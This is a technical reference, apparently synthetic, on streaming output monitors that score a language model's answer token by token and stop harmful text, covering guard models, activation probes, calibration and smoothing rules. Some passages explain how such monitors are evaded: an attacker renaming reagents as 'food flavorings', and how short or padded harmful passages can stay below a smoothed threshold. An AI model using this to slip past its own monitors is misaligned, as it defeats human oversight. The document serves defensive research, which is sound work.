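# Accumulating harm signals over a whole answer in AI output monitors

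## How a monitor checks an answer while it is being written

An output monitor is a classifier that scores a language model's answer during generation and can stop it partway. Operators of chatbots and coding assistants place one between the model and the user because a model's training to refuse harmful requests sometimes fails. A jailbreak (a prompt built to get around that training) may work, or an ordinary conversation may drift into dangerous detail. Checking the user's request first catches some of these cases, but *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) points out that a classifier that reads only the prompt has to reject every prompt that could produce harm from any model. Such a classifier also misses cases where the harm appears only in the answer. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) gives the example of a harmless question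 about pesticide toxicity whose answer turns into a synthesis route several paragraphs in.

### One answer, token by token

A language model generates text in tokens, each a word or part of a word, one after another. The tokens it has generated so far make up the prefix. After each new token the monitor computes a token score, its estimate of harm at that point given the prefix. If x is the user's prompt and y₁ … yₜ are the first t tokens of the answer, the score is

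sₜ = P(harm | x, y₁, …, yₜ)

A stopping rule turns the sequence of scores into a decision to continue or stop. The simplest rule compares each score with a fixed threshold and ends the answer at the first token whose score reaches it. Until then, each token appears on the user's screen as it is generated.

Suppose a user asks how chemists make a certain compound, and the answer opens with a phrase that Lenin and colleagues use as their example: "To synthesise this compound, you would first need". A monitor might score the text so far at 0.02 after the first word, 0.35 after "synthesise" and 0.60 after "need" (these scores are invented). With a threshold of 0.9, the answer continues. If the next words are "a licence", the score drops, but if they begin a list of reagents and quantities, it climbs to 0.93 and the system cuts the answer off. With a threshold of 0.5, the same monitor would have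 stopped both answers at "need", when they were still identical.

The system cannot undo a stop, and Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) account for this when they train their monitor in *Constitutional Classifiers*. What the user then gets depends on the application, which can cut off the text, replace the rest with a safe completion, or let the answer finish and send it to a reviewer.

Most monitors read the prompt along with the answer, since whether "Sure, here is the recipe" is harmful depends on what the user asked for. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe how attackers got past a monitor that read only the output by having the model refer to chemical reagents as "food flavorings". When the researchers switched to a monitor that also read the prompt, paid attackers found serious vulnerabilities about half as often per attempt, although the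 counts behind that rate are small (13 before, 2 after).

### Checking during generation or afterwards

The older practice is to judge the finished answer. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) reports that most open guard models work this way. Qwen, the Alibaba team behind the report, offers one such model and another that scores each token as it arrives. A monitor that checks finished answers can use the whole text, including any disclaimer or turn to harm that comes late. But if the application shows the text as the model produces it, the user has read the harmful part before the verdict comes. If the application holds the text back, the user waits for the full answer plus the check, and loses the word-by-word display that makes a chatbot feel quick. Neither problem arises when the monitor is used to audit stored conversations.

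Checking during generation removes the wait and limits exposure, but some harmful tokens still reach the screen unless the monitor raises the alarm before the harm begins. Lenin and colleagues advise operators who cannot accept this for the most severe topics to hold back a short buffer of text before display, which loses only a little speed.

The larger problem is that the monitor has to judge a fragment. In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on complete answers and then tested them on growing prefixes. Their largest classifier, with 7 billion parameters, wrongly flagged 6.7% of harmless answers when it had the full text and 36.8% when it worked from prefixes. It also missed fewer harmful answers with prefixes (1.6%, down from 7.7%), so part of the change is that it flagged answers more readily. But its F1 score, which combines false alarms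 and missed harm on a scale from 0 to 100, fell from 92.8 to 78.6. Smaller classifiers' scores fell less. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to a mismatch with training, because a classifier trained only on complete answers treats a fragment as a complete answer.

If that is right, training a monitor on partial text should recover most of the loss, and it mostly does. In the same experiment, a monitor of the same size trained on partial text reached an F1 of 97.5. Qwen's two monitors allow a cleaner comparison because they share a developer and come in the same sizes. On six public benchmarks that Lenin and colleagues compiled, the token-by-token version scores 2.5 to 3.1 F1 points below the whole-answer version. Lenin and colleagues' own monitor, HaloGuard 2.0, works token by token and ties with the best whole-answer models at an F1 of 83.6. They chose its thresholds on these same benchmarks,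 and its F1 drops slightly, to 83.3, when they choose the thresholds on one half of the data and test on the other.

So the average penalty for judging early can be small, but it is larger for some kinds of text than others. *FreoStream* (2026) links the missing future tokens to over-refusal of sensitive but benign text. A nurse's question about overdose thresholds or an engineer's question about an exploit would be in this category.

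### Guard models and activation probes

The token scores can come from two kinds of classifier. One is a guard model, a separate language model trained to label text as harmful or harmless. It is usually smaller than the model it monitors, takes the answer's text as input, and does all of its own computation.

An activation probe is a small classifier that reads the generating model's own internal activations, the numbers that the model computes at each of its layers on the way to the next token. The simplest version, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

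zₜ = w · aₜ + b

Here aₜ is the list of activations at token t, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. The result zₜ is a logit, or log-odds score, equal to ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of harm. A positive logit means that harm is more likely than not. Logits of −2, 0 and 3 convert to probabilities of about 0.12, 0.50 and 0.95.

A probe adds little computation because it reads activations that the generating model has to compute anyway. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) explain in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that the only extra computation is running the probe itself, whereas monitoring with a second model of similar ability could double the total. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, a probe that reads 46 layers with 4,096 activations each needs one multiplication and one addition per activation, or about 377,000 operations per token. A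 small guard model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) report a factor of about a million in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, but their probe reads a single layer, and the ratio also depends on the size of the language model used for comparison.

Operation counts only approximate running time. Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar (2026), in *Run One, Get Two*, timed both kinds of monitor on a single graphics card serving one user. A guard model the same size as the generating model added 84–89% to the time per token, while the probe added less than 2%. The generating model generated 336 tokens per second alone, 331 with the probe and 181 with the guard. In such a setup, most of the time is spent fetching the model's weights from memory, and a guard model adds a second set of weights to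 fetch.

In a data centre, a guard can check many answers at once. Lenin and colleagues found that one step of their guard takes 22.2 milliseconds for a single answer and 23.7 milliseconds for 64 answers, or 0.37 milliseconds per token when the time is divided among the 64. The guard also scores each token while the generating model produces the next, so it slows the text down only if its step takes longer than the model's. The hardware still costs money, but the user may not notice any delay.

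It is less clear how much accuracy a probe loses. In tests by Zibakhsh and colleagues, the guard caught 84.7% of harmful answers and the probe caught 71.8% at the same false-alarm rate. Cunningham and colleagues, by contrast, found that their probe let through almost as few jailbreaks as a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, though it flagged harmless scientific requests more often. The first probe reads three layers of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, while the second reads all the layers of Claude Sonnet 4. It seems plausible that a larger model's activations contain more information that a probe can use. Cunningham and colleagues also found that their probe got worse as it read fewer layers.

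Zibakhsh and colleagues propose an intermediate design that reuses the lower half of the generating model and runs a lightly modified copy of the upper half as the monitor. It caught 83.6% of harmful answers and added about 3.5% to the time per token.

### False alarms, misses and delay

A monitor of either kind can make three errors. It can stop a harmless answer (a false alarm), never stop a harmful one (a miss), or stop a harmful one late. Detection delay is the number of tokens between the onset, which is the first token at which the text has become harmful, and the stop. A judge of finished answers can make only the first two errors, since its verdict always comes at the end.

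Zibakhsh and colleagues ran a guard model over 813 harmful answers from a test set that marks the first harmful sentence in each. They set the guard's threshold twice, first so that it would flag at most 5% of a separate set of 1,703 harmless answers, then at most 1%. Converted from their percentages into counts, the outcome was this:

| | Lower threshold (5% limit) | Higher threshold (1% limit) |
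|---|---|---|
| False alarms, of 1,703 harmless answers | at most 85 | at most 17 |
| Harmful answers caught, of 813 | 689 | 496 |
| Misses, of 813 | 124 | 317 |
| Median detection delay | 7 tokens | 17 tokens |

Only the guard's threshold differs between the two columns. Raising it made the guard flag about 68 fewer harmless answers but miss another 193 harmful ones. It also made the guard slower, because a score that rises as the harm unfolds takes longer to reach a higher threshold. Seventeen tokens is roughly a dozen English words, which is a small part of a long set of instructions but may be all of a short one.

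The limit on false alarms holds only for the kind of text on which the researchers set it. On harmless answers from another dataset, the guard flagged 8.6% and 1.9% at the same thresholds, nearly twice the intended rates. An answer also counted as caught even if the first alarm came before or after the marked harmful passage. The first alarm fell inside the passage in 77.1% of the harmful answers at the lower threshold and in only 43.3% at the higher one.

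McKenzie and colleagues found the same trade-off with probes on the related task of recognising high-stakes conversations. Their best probe detected 43% of such conversations at a false-alarm rate of 1%, and substantially more at rates of 20–40%. They conclude that a probe like this could serve as a first filter whose alarms go to a more careful check, but should not act on users directly.

Which threshold is tolerable depends on how rare harmful answers are. If 100 out of 100,000 answers are harmful, then at the rates in the table the lower threshold catches about 85 of them and interrupts up to 5,000 harmless answers. The higher threshold catches 61 and interrupts up to 1,000. Even at the higher threshold, more than nine in ten of the interrupted answers could be harmless, which is why operators push for false-alarm rates far below 1% and why the resulting misses are hard to avoid by adjusting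 the threshold.

The threshold is only one part of the stopping rule. By the 200th token of an answer, the monitor has produced 200 imperfect scores, each from a slightly longer prefix than the last. A rule that uses only the newest score discards the other 199. The rest of this reference covers how to use all the scores to decide when there is enough evidence to stop.

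## Why judging each token alone stops harmless answers early

The simplest stopping rule lets an answer through only if every token's score stays below the threshold, so the outcome depends only on the highest score. The other scores could be much lower or slightly higher without changing the decision.

### The highest score decides

If τ is the threshold, a harmless answer of n tokens becomes a false alarm with probability

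P(max(s₁, …, sₙ) ≥ τ | harmless)

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) defines false-alarm risk in the same way, as the probability that a safe sequence raises an alarm at any step. This probability can only grow as the answer gets longer, because each new token is another chance to cross the threshold and no later token can undo a crossing.

Suppose that each token of a harmless answer has a probability of 0.0001 of reaching the threshold, independently of the others. Over 1,000 tokens, the probability of at least one crossing is

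1 − (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095

A monitor that wrongly flags one harmless token in 10,000 would cut off almost one in ten harmless answers of 1,000 tokens. The share is 1% for answers of 100 tokens and 33% for answers of 4,000 tokens. To cut off only 1% of harmless 1,000-token answers, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one token in 100,000.

Neighbouring prefixes share almost all of their text, so real token scores tend to rise and fall together rather than independently. *ByteMark* (2026), a paper on detecting watermarks in generated text, explains that repeating a test doesn't raise the overall error rate if the tests always fail together, but raises it by the full amount if they fail independently. In the example above, 1,000 harmless tokens contain 0.1 wrong flags on average whatever the correlation, but the correlation determines how many answers contain those flags. If wrong flags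 always came in runs of 20, there would be one run per 200 answers, and the monitor would stop 0.5% of harmless answers instead of the 9.5% it would stop if flags were independent.

A comparison by Garg, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, gives an idea of where real monitors lie between these extremes. They tested Kelp, a monitor that scores each token from the generating model's activations, on answers from three models to two sets of prompts. With the threshold fixed at 0.5, they first judged each answer by the score of its last token and then by its highest score at any token. The share of harmless answers that Kelp flagged was as follows:

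| Generating model | Prompts | Last token's score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | WildGuard | 2.6% | 7.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | S-Eval | 9.2% | 10.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | WildGuard | 3.0% | 8.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | S-Eval | 7.7% | 12.2% |
| InternLM3-8B | WildGuard | 3.7% | 6.7% |
| InternLM3-8B | S-Eval | 3.6% | 7.8% |

The right-hand column has to be at least as large as the left, since an answer's highest score cannot be below its last one. In the first row, false alarms rise from about 37 to about 108 of 1,441 harmless answers. Using the highest score also catches more harmful answers, but not enough to make up for the extra false alarms, and the F1 score falls in five of the six rows. If every token had an independent 2.6% chance of a wrong flag, more than 99% of 200-token answers would contain one, which is far more than the experiment found. The independent calculation is therefore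 better read as a near-worst case than as a forecast.

Kelp is already trained to keep the scores within an answer consistent, because a single false positive halts the whole answer (*Kelp*, 2025). However, Garg and colleagues rebuilt the monitor themselves, and some of their results differ from the original results.

They also sorted the harmless answers by length and divided them into five equal groups. On the S-Eval prompts, Kelp and their own monitor both made most of their false alarms in the longest fifth. Longer answers give a monitor more chances to raise a false alarm, but length may not be the only cause. In a separate experiment on the same sets of prompts, the three models refused between 50% and 85% of the S-Eval prompts that had originally received a safe answer. Refusals are usually short and contain little that could set off a monitor, so the longest fifth probably also contains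 the most sensitive material.

An operator can allow for the number of tokens when setting the threshold. In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) choose the lowest threshold at which no more than a set share of harmless validation answers raises an alarm at any token. This directly controls the false-alarm rate per answer, however the token scores are correlated. The rate will still exceed the limit for answers longer than those in the validation set, and the higher threshold makes the monitor miss more harmful answers.

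### Two answers that no threshold separates

For some pairs of answers, no threshold works. The two series of logits below are invented, and later sections reuse them. Series A comes from a harmless answer with one risky word, and series B comes from an answer whose later part is harmful throughout.

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (harmless) | −3 | −3 | −2 | 4 | −2 | −3 | −3 | −3 | −3 | −3 |
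| B (harmful) | −3 | −2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

If each word is one token, A could be the sentence "Someone hid a bomb there in 1944, the guide explained". Its score jumps to a logit of 4 (a probability of 0.98) at "bomb" and drops at the next word. B's score never goes above a logit of 2 (0.88), but it stays positive from the third token on.

No threshold stops the harmful answer, B, without also stopping the harmless one, A. A threshold of 2 or lower stops both, and one above 4 stops neither. Any threshold in between stops A and lets B run. The threshold of 0.9 from the example in the previous section falls in this range, since it corresponds to a logit of about 2.2.

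A reader can easily tell the two rows apart because eight of B's ten scores are positive and only one of A's is. The single-token rule does not use that difference.

### Words that come too late

In series A, the score is high at "bomb" because the prefix at that point is "Someone hid a bomb". Those words could begin a confession, a thriller or a guided tour, and only later words show which it is. If the system has already acted on the score, a later warning, negation or date cannot lower it. *FreoStream* gives the example of a monitor that blocks a text on preventing overdoses at the word "overdose".

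The prompt can resolve some of these cases, since a question about a wartime museum makes the innocent reading likely from the start. It helps less when the request is ambiguous. A monitor also cannot rely on reassuring words earlier in the answer. Li and colleagues describe an answer that begins by calling poaching illegal and damaging, continues with "However", and then gives a step-by-step guide.

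Garg and colleagues examined what came before their monitor's wrong stops. They had grouped the generating model's activations into 800 recurring patterns and asked a language model to label these as harmful, benign or neutral. Patterns labeled harmful made up 4.95% of those before the stop in 65 harmless answers that the monitor stopped, and 5.95% in 251 harmful answers that it stopped correctly. In harmless answers that ran to the end, they made up 0.23%. The wrongly stopped answers often had an instructional, educational or fictional framing, which is also common in harmful answers.

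By this measure, the beginnings of the wrongly stopped answers looked much more like harmful answers than like other harmless ones. Some of this similarity is expected, because the monitor presumably stopped both groups for similar reasons. The comparison also rests on a small part of the text, because about three quarters of the patterns before a stop had no agreed name. But this monitor adds up risk over tokens instead of acting on a single token's score, so some harmless answers seem hard to recognise from their beginnings even with a better rule.

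### What token labels teach

The way training data marks harm can also make a single word's score too high. The most direct way to train a token-level monitor is to label every token, but doing this by hand is slow and expensive. Li and colleagues generated the labels by rule for FineHarm, a dataset of 12,837 harmful and 16,245 harmless answers.

A language model split each answer into sentences and labelled every sentence as harmful or harmless. The researchers kept a harmful answer only if it contained at least one harmful sentence, and a harmless answer only if all its sentences were harmless. In each harmful sentence, they then marked the nouns, verbs and adjectives as harmful and left words such as prepositions unmarked. They counted every word in a harmless sentence as harmless.

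One answer in FineHarm explains how to break into an email account and includes the step "Find the victim's email address". If that sentence counts as harmful, the rule labels "find", "victim", "email" and "address" harmful, though most of these words are harmless almost everywhere else. In harmful answers to harmful prompts, 46.0% of sentences and 32.8% of words are labelled harmful. If harmful sentences are about as long as the others, the rule labels about seven in ten of their words harmful.

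Such labels could teach a monitor to react to keywords, but training also rewards the use of context because the same words appear in harmless sentences with the opposite label. Li and colleagues chose this rule after trying two others. One marked tokens whose probability differed strongly between an uncensored language model and its safety-trained version, and the other marked the words that a language model deleted to make the answer harmless. Monitors trained on these labels passed 82.6% and 94.4% of harmless answers, respectively, compared with 97.9% for the rule based on nouns, verbs and adjectives. All three figures describe verdicts on whole answers, so they do not show whether the monitors responded to the right words.

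Li and colleagues also found that their monitor, the Streaming Content Monitor, stops mainly at verbs and nouns, which they take as a sign that it attends to harmful actions and their objects. They may be right, but a monitor that had learned only keywords would stop at the same kinds of words, because the labels marked only nouns, verbs and adjectives as harmful. They acknowledge that this labeling rule may miss subtler aspects of harm.

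A monitor trained on FineHarm could also learn a shortcut based on the prompt, which it reads along with the answer. About 68% of FineHarm's answers to harmful prompts are harmful, compared with 1.6% of its answers to harmless prompts. The monitor could therefore learn to give high scores from the first token whenever the request looks harmful. On FineHarm this would usually produce the correct verdict, but it would also stop answers before any harm had appeared.

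### How often and how early monitors stop

Li and colleagues' comparison of prefixes with whole answers gives the clearest evidence of how often harmless answers are stopped early. At the false-alarm rates given in the previous section, their largest classifier, built on Qwen2.5-7B, wrongly stopped roughly 600 of about 1,600 harmless test answers when it judged prefixes. It raised 110 false alarms when it judged whole answers.

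These wrong stops happened even though the rule required ten flagged tokens. Li and colleagues had tuned both the threshold for flagging a token and the number of flags needed to stop, and the best combination for this classifier was 0.9 and ten. With the same scores and threshold, stopping at the first flag would have interrupted at least as many harmless answers. However, both settings were the highest the researchers tried, and they tuned for the overall F1 score. A wider search aimed at few false alarms might have found a rule that stopped fewer harmless answers.

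The share of harmless answers that passed fell more for larger classifiers, by 9 percentage points for the version with 0.5 billion parameters, 19 points for 1.5 billion and 30 points for 7 billion. The reason is unclear. The largest classifier was also the weakest of the three on complete answers, so its training may have gone less well, and its result can't be assumed to apply to all classifiers of that size.

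The Streaming Content Monitor of the same size, trained on FineHarm's token labels, passed 97.72% of harmless answers and needed only four flags at a threshold of 0.7. So whatever the monitor learned about keywords from those labels, it raised few false alarms on FineHarm's own test set. That leaves the other kind of early refusal, in which the monitor stops a harmful answer before the harm begins.

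The Streaming Content Monitor stopped harmful answers after reading 18% of the text on average, and it stopped about half of them within the first 10%. Li and colleagues present this as timely detection. De Negri and colleagues object that such figures measure how much of an answer the monitor read, not whether the harm had already begun. For example, stopping after 18% of the text would be early enough to block a harmful recipe that starts halfway through the answer, but too late if the recipe is in the second sentence.

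Telling these cases apart requires marking where the harm begins. For *NExT-Guard*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had human annotators mark the tokens with explicitly risky content in 300 answers from public benchmarks, and took the first marked token as the onset of harm. They then recorded where each monitor first triggered, as a fraction of the answer's length. The two monitors trained on token labels, the Streaming Content Monitor and the 8-billion-parameter token-by-token version of Qwen3Guard, triggered near the start of answers far more often than the marked harm began there. The researchers' own monitor, which uses no token labels, followed the human marks more closely.

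They attribute the early stops to overfitting on keywords. The result fits that explanation, but it also fits a monitor that predicts harm from the prompt and a compliant opening. They show a few cases in which Qwen3Guard triggers too early even without the prompt, which counts against the second explanation for those cases. The comparison is also limited because the researchers picked answers in which the harm was easy to locate, tested competitors of their own system, and compared the overall distributions of stopping points. Two distributions can match even if the monitor is early on some answers and late on others.

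Stopping a harmful answer before the harmful part begins may even be welcome, because the user sees none of the harm. But the monitor may have acted on text that harmless answers also contain. Fang and colleagues' 300 answers cannot be used to measure how often that happens, because each has a marked harmful passage.

### Over-confidence and calibration

Even a calibrated monitor can stop a harmless answer early. A monitor is calibrated if, for example, 90% of the prefixes it scores at 0.9 go on to become harmful answers. If only 60% do, the monitor is over-confident in the statistical sense at that score. One wrong stop isn't enough to show this, because a calibrated monitor is still wrong about one in ten of the prefixes it scores at 0.9.

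Perfect calibration would remove much of the problem with repeated decisions. If each score were the true probability that the answer is harmful given the prefix, at least 90% of the answers whose scores reached 0.9 would be harmful. This would hold no matter how many tokens had come before, because the score would already account for them. The rule would still wait too long to stop an answer like B, but it would not stop many like A.

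Real scores fall short of this partly because of the mix of texts the monitors are trained on. In FineHarm, 44% of the answers are harmful. Suppose a monitor is calibrated on that mix and an operator then uses it where one answer in 1,000 is harmful. If the harmful and harmless answers otherwise resemble those in the training data, the monitor's logit is about 6.7 too high. Correcting it would lower the peak in series A from 4 to about −2.7, and the probability from 98% to 6%.

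Measuring calibration on prefixes is difficult because it requires knowing how each answer would have continued. Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, estimated this by sampling. They took short prefixes, had the generating model continue each one 16 times, and used a classifier to judge the results. The share of harmful continuations served as the true risk of that prefix. They then sorted each monitor's scores into ten bins and computed the expected calibration error:

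ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |average score in bin b − average true risk in bin b|

Here n_b is the number of prefixes in bin b and N is the total. After ten tokens, the error ranged from 0.01 to 0.32 for the token-by-token version of Qwen3Guard and from 0.03 to 0.22 for the Streaming Content Monitor, depending on the generating model and the prompts. Both averaged about 0.13 over the nine combinations, so the scores in a typical bin were off by about 13 percentage points.

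This is the closest existing measurement, but it does not establish over-confidence, because the formula takes absolute values and so counts scores that are too low the same as scores that are too high. There are signs of both errors. In a test with jailbreak prompts from AdvBench, 16.7% of attacks succeeded when Qwen3Guard's scores after ten tokens were used, compared with 53.8% without a monitor, so some harmful answers must have received low early scores. The Streaming Content Monitor also learned from labels that mark harmful words, so its scores need not match the probability that the whole answer is harmful. A direct test would report whether high scores are too high or too low, and would include ordinary harmless prompts. No such test of harm monitors on prefixes appears to have been published.

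Guard models can be miscalibrated even when they read more than a fragment. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports calibration errors between 0.09 and 0.26 for thirteen guard models on standard benchmarks rather than prefixes. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) presents a guard with a lower error of 0.043, which a simple correction called temperature scaling reduces to 0.015.

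Temperature scaling divides all of a monitor's logits by the same constant, which makes extreme scores more moderate but keeps their order. If the constant is 2, the highest score in series A falls from 4 to 2 and the highest in series B from 2 to 1, so any threshold low enough to stop B still stops A.

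## Averaging and counting token scores before stopping

Changing the threshold or rescaling the scores without changing their order cannot separate series A from series B, so the stopping rule has to use several scores together. The easiest way to do this is to keep the monitor unchanged and change only the rule applied to its scores. The new rule can average the recent scores, which is called smoothing, or count how many scores have crossed a threshold.

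Both approaches assume that harm spans more than one word. *PGuard* (2026), which describes a token-by-token monitor for models that handle images and text, states that safety risks typically show up across phrases or passages rather than in isolated tokens. If so, harmful text produces a run of high scores, while a risky word in harmless text produces a short spike. PGuard also uses this observation to save computation, with an optional setting that scores only one token in every p.

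### Four rules on the two example answers

A sliding-window mean is the plain average of the last M logits:

mₜ = (sum of the last M logits, up to and including zₜ) / M

An exponential moving average mixes the newest logit with the previous average:

eₜ = γ · zₜ + (1 − γ) · eₜ₋₁

The weight γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.25, the newest token contributes 25% of the average, the one before it about 19%, and the one before that about 14%. A token's share shrinks by a quarter with every new token but never reaches zero.

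The two counting rules flag each token whose score reaches the threshold. One rule stops the answer at the second flagged token, wherever the first one was. The other stops it only when two neighbouring tokens are flagged.

With a threshold of 0 and the first logit as the starting value of the moving average, the averages develop as follows:

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
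| A, logit | −3 | −3 | −2 | 4 | −2 | −3 | −3 | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| A, mean of last four | – | – | – | −1.00 | −0.75 | −0.75 | −1.00 | −2.75 | −3.00 | −3.00 |
| A, moving average (0.25) | −3.00 | −3.00 | −2.75 | −1.06 | −1.30 | −1.72 | −2.04 | −2.28 | −2.46 | −2.60 |
| B, logit | −3 | −2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B, mean of last four | – | – | – | −0.75 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
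| B, moving average (0.25) | −3.00 | −2.75 | −1.81 | −1.11 | −0.33 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.83 | 1.12 | 1.34 |

The decisions are then:

| Rule | A (harmless) | B (harmful) |
|---|---|---|
| Any single token | stops at token 4 | stops at token 3 |
| Mean of last four | continues (peak −0.75) | stops at token 5 |
| Moving average, weight 0.25 | continues (peak −1.06) | stops at token 6 |
| Moving average, weight 0.4 | stops at token 4 (0.04) | stops at token 5 |
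| Two flags in total | continues | stops at token 4 |
| Two flags in a row | continues | stops at token 4 |

Four of the six rules separate the two answers, which no threshold on single scores could do. But they stop B one to three tokens later than the single-token rule does.

The two moving averages show that whether an answer is stopped can depend on the weight. With a weight of 0.4, the word "bomb" alone lifts the average of series A from −2.6 to 0.04, just enough to end the answer. With a weight below about 0.39, the word would not end it. The formula doesn't determine which weight is right, so an operator has to find one by testing on data.

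The operator also has to set the weight and threshold together. Under the moving average with weight 0.25, A never rises above −1.06, so the operator could lower the threshold to −1 without stopping A. The monitor would then stop B at token 5 instead of token 6. Smoothing flattens the spikes in harmless answers, which allows a lower threshold, and the lower threshold removes part of the delay that smoothing causes. With the four-token mean, lowering the threshold can't stop B sooner without also stopping A, because B's average at token 4 equals A's peak.

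### Smoothing in Constitutional Classifiers++

The best-documented use of smoothing in a monitor for a commercial model is in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, where Cunningham and colleagues train an activation probe on the averages of 16 consecutive logits. They expect harmful content to produce consistent evidence over many tokens rather than an isolated spike.

The researchers train the probe with a window mean but replace it with an exponential moving average once the probe is running. A window mean drops its oldest logit when a new one arrives, so the monitor must store the last 16 logits for every answer in progress. For the moving average, it stores only the previous average. Sixteen numbers take up little memory compared with the activations that the probe reads at each token, so the main benefit is probably simpler software. The paper does not give the weight of the moving average,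 and the researchers did not try training with it, because the window worked well and was easy to implement.

A monitor that averages over a 16-token window also has no average to check before the 16th token. During training, Cunningham and colleagues leave out these early positions unless the whole text is shorter than the window, in which case they average the scores of all its tokens. An operator could also average the available scores at run time, but the first few averages would rest on one or two scores and be as noisy as single-token scores. If the monitor also scores the prompt, the scores of the prompt's last tokens can fill the window.

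They also varied the length of the window. The share of jailbreaks that got past the probe fell as the window grew from a single token, was lowest at around 16 tokens and rose again for much longer windows. They set each probe's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, so the comparison includes the benefit of the lower threshold that smoothing permits. It does not separate the effect of averaging at run time from that of training, because they trained a new probe for each window length. The next section covers their test of training with and without smoothing.

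### Averaging logits or probabilities

Averaging logits and averaging probabilities can lead to different decisions. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so one token in a window of 16 can raise their mean by at most 1/16, but logits have no such limit. If the spike in series A were 8 instead of 4, the token's probability would barely change, from 0.98 to 0.9997, but the four-token mean of the logits would rise from −0.75 to 0.25, which would stop the answer. The four-token mean of the probabilities would stay at about 0.32.

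The same thing happens in the other direction. Three tokens with a logit of 2 and one with a logit of −12 have a mean logit of −1.5, so the answer continues, but their mean probability is 0.66. One token scored as extremely harmless can cancel several scored as fairly harmful. Averaging logits gives more influence to extreme scores, which is sensible if those scores are reliable but risky otherwise. Averaging probabilities is more like counting, since any score far above the threshold contributes close to 1 and any score far below it close to 0.

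*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, a 2025 Anthropic post by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, uses a moving average of probabilities. The average starts at 0 and has a weight of 0.5, which did best in preliminary experiments, and each text is judged by the highest value the average reaches. With a threshold of 0.5, this rule stops both answers in the example series at token 4, where the average reaches 0.53 for A and 0.57 for B. With a threshold of 0.6, it stops only B, at token 5. Because the weight is 0.5, a single token after a long stretch of near-zero scores cannot lift the average much above 0.5, however extreme its logit.

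The post also gives a rare direct measurement of how much the run-time rule matters. The researchers trained a probe on the average activation of each text, then tested it in two ways on prompts seeking information about biological weapons. One version averaged over the whole text again. The other scored every token, applied the moving average and took its maximum. Both used the same probe, so any difference comes from how they combined the evidence. The measure of detection covered false-alarm rates from 0.1% to 10%. With whole-text averaging, the probe did worse than the smallest separate classifier in the comparison, which adds about 0.6% to the cost of running the main model. With the moving average, it did better than a classifier that adds 2% and worse than one that adds 9%.

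They explain the gap by dilution. The dangerous content may be a tiny part of a long text, so averaging over the whole text hides it. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that averaging over recent tokens works better than averaging over the whole text, but it doesn't compare recent averages with single-token scores. It has two further limits for output monitors. The probe read prompts, which arrive complete, so there was no delay to measure. The attack prompts in the test data were also written against other classifiers, so nobody had yet tried to get past this one.

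### How short a harmful passage can be

Every average can overlook a passage that is too short. How short can be worked out for a simplified monitor that gives every harmless token the same logit b and every harmful token the same logit h, with the threshold τ between them. When a window of M tokens contains L harmful ones, its mean is

[L · h + (M − L) · b] / M

This exceeds τ when L · (h − b) is greater than M · (τ − b), that is, when

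L > M · (τ − b) / (h − b)

For a window of 16 tokens, with b = −3, h = 3 and τ = 0, L must be greater than 16 · 3/6 = 8, so the monitor catches a harmful run only if it is at least nine tokens long. Nine tokens are about seven English words, which is longer than a password or a phone number.

Under this formula, an operator can reduce the minimum number of harmful tokens by shortening the window or lowering the threshold. Halving the window halves the minimum, and lowering the threshold to −1 reduces it from nine tokens to six. A more confident monitor can be slower, because giving harmless text a logit of −6 instead of −3 raises the minimum from nine tokens to 11.

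Harmful tokens don't have to be consecutive to count towards L, but enough of them must fall within one window. In the example, more than half of the tokens in some window have to score high. An answer that surrounded each harmful phrase with at least as much harmless text could stay below the threshold throughout, if the monitor's scores dropped back to −3 in between.

That condition may not hold. A prefix that contains a stolen password still contains it 20 tokens later. A monitor that took this fully into account would keep its score high after the harmful words had passed, so even a short harmful passage would produce a long run of high scores. In monitors that have learned to mark individual harmful words, the score is meant to drop at the next harmless word. L is best understood as the number of high scores, which can be larger or smaller than the number of harmful tokens.

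For a moving average, the calculation starts from an average that has settled at b. After L harmful tokens it has reached

h − (h − b) · (1 − γ)ᴸ

A fair comparison with a window requires a weight that looks back equally far. The tokens in a 16-token window are on average 7.5 tokens old, counting the newest as 0. In a moving average the mean age is (1 − γ)/γ, which equals 7.5 when γ = 2/17, or about 0.12. With this weight, the moving average crosses the threshold after six harmful tokens, three sooner than the window. Its advantage depends on how high the harmful tokens score:

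| Logit of harmful tokens | Tokens needed, window of 16 | Tokens needed, moving average (2/17) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 4 |
| 3 | 9 | 6 |
| 1 | 13 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 14 | 16 |

The moving average reacts faster than the window mean to strong evidence because it gives the most weight to the newest tokens. It reacts more slowly to weak evidence because old, harmless scores always keep some weight. It is also about twice as sensitive to a single extreme score, since the newest token makes up 2/17 of the moving average and only 1/16 of the window mean.

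### How much smoothing helps, and how much is too much

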